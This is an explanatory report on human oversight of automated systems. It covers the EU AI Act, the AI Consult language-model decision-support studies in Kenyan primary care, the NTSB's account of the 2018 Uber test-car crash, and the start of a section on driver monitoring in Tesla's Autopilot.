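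European law relies partly on the same barrier. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Providers must also help them remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak defence, given that the doctors in the simulation knew the system was unproven and still failed to stop 13 unsafe recommendations. The Act sets no minimum for how often users must catch errors, but the word "effectively" gives regulators a reason to ask for evidence of how often they do.

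An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The later date covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so it would probably apply to a dosing system sold in the EU.

### Distance from clinical use

In 2018, the team planned to test the AI Clinician in British hospitals and to commercialise it, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues wrote that a prospective evaluation was under way. Their 2024 eye-tracking paper placed the experiment at technology readiness level 5–6, meaning basic validation of a prototype in a realistic setting. In the 2025 simulation paper, Festor and colleagues wrote that such systems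 were not yet in clinical use.

None of these studies measured whether patients do better when doctors receive the advice. The same gap exists across the field. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes most of the evidence on AI for fluid treatment as retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses. The doctors in the 2023 experiment rated evidence from randomised trials as more important than observational evidence when deciding whether to use such a system, but no randomised evidence exists yet for the AI Clinician.

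## AI Consult: a language model that checks clinicians' work in Kenya

The AI Clinician is still a research system, but AI Consult has run during tens of thousands of ordinary consultations in Nairobi. It supports clinical decisions using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can read a clinician's notes and comment on them in writing. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary-care clinics in and around the city, developed it with the supplier of its electronic record.

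Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and one year of supervised practice. Officers treat people of all ages with all kinds of illness, often without a specialist to ask. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult showed a yellow alert advising her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

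### From reminders to a button

Penda began in 2019–20 by adding fixed decision trees to the electronic record to remind officers of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose within a year from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Penda was also running other quality programmes, so the rise cannot be credited to the reminders alone. The reminders covered few conditions, and officers still had trouble with histories, diagnoses and treatment.

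The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, could comment on any condition, but the officer had to click a button during the visit and choose what to get feedback on. Officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Penda's quality team audited 100 cases from this version and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The panel judged that the advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, but found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, Penda's audit would have had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding no harmful advice. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, which is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own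 audit.

### Running in the background

The second version, launched in January 2025, runs without the officer having to request it. The record software sends the notes to the model as the officer completes each stage of the visit: vital signs and main complaint, history and examination, tests, diagnosis, and treatment. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics, and examples of good and bad notes. The model returns a colour, a reason, and a suggested action.

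| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

Officers can leave their decision unchanged even after a red alert. The first design had only red alerts. Penda added yellow alerts for problems that did not justify an interruption. It added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

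Deciding when to call the model was hard. Penda considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The designers therefore made the software call the model whenever the officer left an important field in the record.

This caused a new fault, a loop of pop-ups. A red alert about an earlier stage could appear while an officer was halfway through the clinical notes. Acknowledging the alert counted as leaving the notes, so the software sent the unfinished notes to the model, which could raise another red alert. Engineers found the loop in testing and stopped acknowledgements from triggering a new check.

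Penda set the alert thresholds mainly by rewriting the model's instructions and examples. It required a red alert whenever vital signs were missing, because an officer cannot safely choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered many red alerts. These were medically reasonable, but acting on them all would have required officers to write far fuller histories than usual, so Penda made this threshold more lenient to avoid alert fatigue.

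Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which was fast and good at learning from a few examples. Reasoning models can do better on difficult medical questions but take longer to answer, and Penda decided that late advice would be of little use. When Penda's staff watched officers at work in every clinic, they found that many simultaneous requests were slowing the tool down, which testing had not revealed. Engineers rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

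Penda also changed the officers' work to suit the tool. Some officers had been writing their notes after sending the patient to collect medicines, so coaches asked them to write them during the visit, while the advice could still affect the patient's care.

### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues all work for Penda or OpenAI, except for one author at Nairobi County. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the care and took part in the analysis. Both organisations had an interest in a favourable result, although this does not invalidate the findings.

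From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The model ran unseen for the other clinicians, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have received. The study included 39,849 visits.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment, with 1 or 2 meaning a clinically important error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

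| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 22–41% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 1–19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% | 14 |

The reductions are relative, but the error rates can be estimated from the last column. The physicians must have found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. For diagnosis, the figures are about 35% and 29%. AI Consult therefore seems to have prevented a useful number of errors, but most still occurred.

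The physicians often disagreed with one another. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They also judged the care only from the notes, which tended to be longer when the clinician had the tool. A fuller note can make the same care look better, especially for the patient's history, where the improvement was largest.

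The colours partly matched the physicians' judgements. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's final response on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The 34% matters for safety because an officer could easily take a green tick as confirmation that the treatment is right.

### Coaching and learning

At first, clinicians rarely acted on red alerts. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final response at any stage was still red. The rate started at 35–40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts.

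In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others, managers recognised clinicians who used it well, and each clinician learned how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% in this period, up from a statistically insignificant 4% in the first month. Korom and colleagues attribute the improvement to active deployment, but Penda had also been improving the software's speed and reliability, so this was probably only part of the reason.

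The share of visits that produced a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. They may also have been learning to write notes that drew fewer alerts. Reductions in treatment errors were larger, at 19% and 22%, when the notes were rated by two OpenAI models instead of by physicians. The researchers acknowledge that this could be because clinicians were already writing for a language model.

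A left-in-red target has the same weakness. An officer can lower the rate by improving the treatment, but also by rewording the note or following bad advice.

Penda's safety reporting system recorded 12 incidents during the study, and reviewers found none in which the advice caused harm. In three cases, including one involving a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative. An infant with low oxygen levels died after the model raised several red alerts. This happened early in the first month, when officers could not reliably see such alerts, so it is unclear whether anyone read them.

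### The 2026 randomised trial

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond. A more independent group then tested the tool's effect on patients in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, 52 with the tool and 51 without, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research, and two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

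Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the trial's ethics committees and independent safety board provided the main outside scrutiny. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure. This included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, a need for unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool.

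| Outcome within 14 days | With AI Consult (4,693 patients) | Without (4,654 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, and for rare events it approximates the ratio of the two risks. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failure.

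The same six physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. But when the researchers counted particular decisions, they found no significant improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. The tool seemed to lead officers to cheaper antibiotics, saving about $0.15 per patient, while the model cost $0.04 per patient.

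### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

Officers without the tool did slightly better in the raw percentages (an odds ratio of about 1.08), but officers with it did better after adjustment (0.77). The most likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, because their patients are sicker or find it harder to get medicines, the group with a larger share of its patients from those clinics will look worse.

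The following hypothetical figures show how this works. The tool prevents a quarter of failures at both clinics.

| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 of 4,000 (3%) | 80 of 2,000 (4%) |
| B | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 40 of 4,000 (1%) |
| Both | 135 of 6,000 (2.25%) | 120 of 6,000 (2%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because two-thirds of its patients attended clinic A, where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A few officers with unusually many failures could also distort the raw totals, since each officer belonged to only one group.

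Adjustment is the right approach when clinics differ and patients are unevenly spread among them. But a result that changes direction under adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model, and the confidence interval is also consistent with no effect. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which matches the adjusted odds ratio, but does not mention that the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

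Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the effect for each clinic, and the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their method pulls uncertain results from small clinics towards the overall average.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied red alerts.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
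|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Cases of full adherence and refusal total only 427, so the panel must have considered at least 289 of the 573 partial responses, or just over half, unjustified.

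Most of the advice was sound, but like the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen, it had limited influence on the people receiving it. A more accurate model could improve at most the roughly 8% of alerts that the panel did not rate as appropriate, while there was much more room to improve how officers responded. The counts do not show why officers responded as they did. In the 2025 survey, some clinicians complained that the tool suggested drugs they could not get locally. One said it advised against injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting up all medication. Officers may also have had good reasons that they did not write down.

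### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

Many people who visit a primary-care clinic would recover whatever the officer did, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Withholding an unnecessary antibiotic from a child with a cold is a better decision, but the child recovers either way. Other benefits come too late to be measured at 14 days. Njeri's patient with the heart defect might have seemed well for that long without a referral, and untreated high blood pressure can take years to cause a stroke.

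Patients' own reports can make worse care look better. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought further care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate medicine. Some patients were probably disappointed not to get the medicine they wanted.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The number needed is roughly proportional to:

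[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The expression equals 295 for a fall from 2% to 1%, and 1,375 for a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Detecting the smaller but still worthwhile benefit would therefore have required about 42,000 patients. For hospitalisations and deaths, which are rarer, the researchers estimated they would need more than 100,000.

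The comparison may also have understated the benefit because the trial began in the same clinics just four days after the earlier study ended. Some officers in the group without the tool had probably used it until that month, and anything they had learned from it would narrow the difference between the groups.

A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with less training than Kenyan clinical officers examined patients, drafted a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently, and later compared the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which.

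The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the feedback helped them give better care in 95% of cases. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this by less than one percentage point. Academic doctors who reviewed the notes of 59 of the patients found that the error rate fell by 16 points. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found a drop of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

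The academic doctors may have been better judges of long-term risks such as high blood pressure. The 59 patients were also an unusual group, chosen because the physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different. Even so, the result weakens the evidence from Penda, where physicians who had never seen the patients rated diagnosis and treatment.

### When the advice is wrong

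At Penda, 42 of the 1,000 red alerts came with advice that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A randomised experiment in Pakistan tested what happens when bad advice is much more common. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

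| Measure | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Both differences were statistically significant. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages include the three cases with correct advice, so if both groups did equally well on those, the share of correct diagnoses in the cases with errors was only about 62%. This is strong evidence of automation bias, although a small experiment with written cases and planted errors cannot show how often the bias harms patients.

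AI Consult has some protection against this because officers write down their own diagnosis and treatment before the model comments on them. But recording a judgement first helps only if the clinician knows enough to defend it. The Nigerian health workers also drafted a plan first, and they did little better than chance at choosing the recommendations that would bring it closer to the physician's.

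Another option is to warn clinicians when the advice itself looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a follow-up trial with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, in which the advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on the judgement of three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw only the recommendations. AI Consult's colours rate only the officer's work, so adding a similar check on the model's advice could be useful.

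## Uber's 2018 test-car crash and its human monitor

Clinicians who used AI Consult were already treating the patient when its advice arrived, whereas the operator of an automated test car mostly watches the car drive and steps in if it makes a mistake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the operator of a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was streaming a television show on her phone when the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

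The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not decide legal liability, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account.

### What Uber knew about the road

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system that it was developing towards SAE Level 4. The system combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It could drive only on routes that Uber had already mapped.

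Herzberg was crossing a road with a 45 mph limit, about 115 metres from the nearest marked crossing. Signs directed pedestrians to the crossing, but the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path. The city later counted 66 pedestrians along this stretch in one day, although a musical event nearby had probably raised the number.

Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators regularly encountered pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. Uber trained operators for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies as pedestrians. Although the company knew about the hazard, its engineers had not designed the software to account for it, and Uber left operators to handle it.

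### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | System's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | First detection; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
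| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

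### Why the system could not predict her path

A system needs an object's position at two or more times to estimate its speed and direction. Suppose a pedestrian is 6 metres from the car's lane and, a second later, 4.5 metres from it. At that pace, she will reach the lane in three more seconds. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly had to start again with a single position.

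In place of the missing information, the software used an assumption based on the type of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, which for Herzberg meant moving parallel to the car and never meeting it. It treated an unknown object as stationary. Both assumptions were wrong for someone walking across the road, and the software kept switching between them.

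The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because she was not at a crossing. It could still have predicted from her measured movement that she would cross, but only while it continued to classify her as a pedestrian.

### One second without braking

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. So when avoiding a collision required harder braking than their limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the danger remained afterwards and braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

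IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* points out that the car could still have slammed on its brakes at this stage. How much that would have achieved can be estimated with the formula for steady braking:

v² = u² − 2ad

Here u is the initial speed, a the deceleration, d the distance and v the final speed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the collision point. Immediate braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, so removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference.

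Predicting the pedestrian's path earlier would have helped far more. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped by braking steadily at about 2.7 m/s², less than 40% of the braking limit.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled both whenever it was driving the car. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

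Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In the simulations, a car using Volvo's braking system avoided her 17 times and hit her at under 10 mph the other three times. These results may be optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had designed the system to detect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going in the crash. But independent testers at Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

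### The operator's job

Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, watch the road and the system, and take over in an emergency. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet. The operator in Tempe had completed a three-week training course and driven this route in automated mode 73 times.

An inward-facing camera recorded the operator throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash, about 23 minutes earlier. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times. She last looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction.

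The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view.

Earlier in the same trip, the operator showed that she could take control when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was disengaging, and she took over three seconds later. She might have reacted faster in an emergency, but the alert before the collision gave her only 0.2 seconds, which is too little time for any operator to respond.

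### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat and monitored the road, while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person. This allowed it to run more test cars.

The second person had also helped to watch the road. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently, they would both be looking away about 12% of the time. A colleague in the next seat would also probably make an operator less inclined to watch television.

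Uber had little to replace that check. Supervisors could review the camera recordings but rarely did, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators through these reviews who had broken the ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

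The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, handled safety as an extra duty. Uber relied on its operators as the main safeguard in an emergency, and 18 violations found through occasional checks should have made it question that safeguard.

### Why watching is hard

In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double step. The task was simple and the volunteers were trying, but double steps were rare, and the volunteers missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour.

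A test car is harder to monitor because it usually drives well. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less often when a system seldom fails, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument. Improving the software could therefore make each remaining error more dangerous, unless the company also changes how it supports the operator.

The operator's phone began streaming at 9:16 p.m., shortly before the car reached public roads, so she did not start streaming because she grew bored during that trip. Fading attention therefore does not fully explain the Tempe crash. The NTSB describes her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency. These descriptions are compatible if she had learned from months of uneventful trips that she could get away with not watching.

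### How the Board divided responsibility

| Party | Role in the crash, according to the NTSB |
|---|---|
| Operator | Probable cause: she failed to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her |
| Uber | Contributing: inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and too little protection against complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture |
| Herzberg | Contributing: she crossed outside a marked crossing while impaired by drugs |
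| Arizona's transport department | Contributing: insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing |

The Board found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, which may have affected her perception and judgement. Even so, a person crossing in the wrong place was a foreseeable hazard, and Uber had anticipated it in its training.

Although the Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, also faulted Uber. In comments quoted in Automotive Fleet's *NTSB Proposed Tightened Regulations for Autonomous Vehicle Tests*, he called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of actions and decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

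### Prosecution and the moral crumple zone

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) extends the term to cases where people wrongly blame a human who had limited control over an automated system. In EPIC's summary, the nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology. An Observer column reproduced on Memex applies the idea to the Uber operator.

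The outcome in court fits the idea, since the operator was convicted and nobody at the company that designed her job was charged. She also had no control over the suppressed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to have her work alone.

However, she had more control than the definition suggests, and the case for holding her responsible is strong. She could have braked at any time, knew that Uber banned phones, and had been trained to watch for people crossing in the wrong place. She had accepted the job of watching the road, and her failure to do it put other people at risk.

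But that does not mean she was a reliable safeguard, or that blaming her was enough to make the next test safe. The other phone violations suggest that Uber would have had the same weaknesses with a different operator. The idea of the moral crumple zone is more convincing here as a criticism of blaming only the operator than as a defence of what she did.

### Uber's changes and its safety case

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. These limits are an improvement, but volunteers in Mackworth's vigilance experiments missed more signals after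 half an hour.

The engineers made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. They removed the one-second suppression, let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. They also changed the frequency of Uber's radars and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command should take priority. These two changes resolved the original conflict, so the Volvo safety system could stay on.

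In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Because Uber ran this test itself on a known case, the result is better evidence that the company had fixed these faults than that the car could handle other hazards.

Uber submitted a voluntary safety self-assessment to the federal road safety regulator in November 2018 and published a safety case framework in 2019. The framework's main claim was that Uber's self-driving vehicles were acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Supporting claims covered, for example, how well the vehicles drove, what happened when something failed, and whether the company learned from experience. The framework set out the structure of the argument but did not include the evidence needed to judge it.

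A safety case for testing in Tempe would have been useful before the crash. In it, Uber would have had to claim that a lone operator would notice a hazard and brake in time. To support that claim, the company would have needed to check its recordings to see how often operators watched the road.

### What happened to the recommendations

The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the organisation. In 2019 Uber expected this to take four to five years, but it sold its self-driving group to another developer, Aurora, in early 2021. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the Board closed the recommendation in April 2024, though the closure alone does not show that the original plan was completed.

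The Board also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads, and to evaluate them. At the time, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. NHTSA (2020) declined, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest route to transparency and safety. The lack of an agreed method is a reasonable objection to grading driving software, but a regulator does not need one to ask whether companies check that operators are watching the road.

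The Board recommended that Arizona require a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators before allowing tests, and that it have experts review the plan. When the Board reported, 20 months after the crash, the state had not changed its rules, and other companies could still test there as Uber had. The Board also recommended that the association of state motor vehicle administrators encourage similar rules across the country.

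Pennsylvania had already issued guidance in 2018, which officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced. It asks companies testing above 25 mph to use two operators or give a single operator enhanced training. The scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied for a permit. At the federal level, NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still lists among the Board's findings the lack of any risk-management requirements for such tests.

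## Tesla's driver assistance and the inattentive driver

Uber paid and trained its test car operator to watch the road, but Tesla's customers have to do much the same job in their own cars without training. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its older driver assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla, regulators and courts still disagree about how much the design of such a system is to blame when a driver stops watching the road.

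### What the car does and what the driver must do

Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes, follows a route and handles junctions. Both are SAE Level 2 driver assistance systems, so the driver must watch the road throughout and correct any mistake the system makes, even without a warning.

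Tesla says FSD can drive "almost anywhere with your active supervision, requiring minimal intervention" (quoted in Tesla North, *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims*, 2025). As Bainbridge argued, active supervision and minimal intervention conflict, because people find it hard to supervise a machine that rarely requires them to intervene.

Tesla at first monitored drivers only through a sensor that measured torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, the car showed a message, then sounded an alarm, and finally slowed down. Torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and an attentive driver with a light grip may get a warning.

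In 2021 Tesla began using a camera inside the car to monitor the driver, and since 2024 FSD has relied mainly on the camera, with the steering wheel as a fallback. A camera can detect when a driver is looking at their lap, but not when a driver facing the road is thinking about something else.

### Misuse that a designer can predict

Foreseeable misuse is use that the designer does not intend but can predict from how people normally behave. One example is a driver reading messages while Autopilot steers. This breaks the rules, but a car that steers well for an hour makes it tempting, so the car's designers have to treat it as a hazard. They can influence this behaviour through the product's name, the roads on which it works and the timing of its alerts.

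A system's name affects what drivers expect of it. NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot crashes, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), criticises the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the car does not need its driver, whereas rival manufacturers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". Tesla's executives have encouraged the same impression of FSD. According to Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, the finance chief compared it to a personal chauffeur, and Elon Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would soon let drivers text. Tesla had not done so six months later.

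The hazards Autopilot meets depend on the road. A motorway has no crossing traffic, stop signs or pedestrians. The Associated Press (2024) reported that safety advocates have long worried that Autopilot was not designed for any other kind of road, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere.

The longer a car waits to alert an inattentive driver, the farther it travels without anyone watching the road. At 70 mph, it covers more than 300 metres during a 10-second delay.

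### The first fatal crashes

The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash, also investigated several fatal crashes involving Autopilot. In 2016 a Tesla in Williston, Florida, drove under a lorry crossing the highway. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, but the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. In 2018 a Tesla in Mountain View, California, steered into a motorway barrier while its driver was apparently playing a game on his phone. In 2019 another Tesla drove under a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida.

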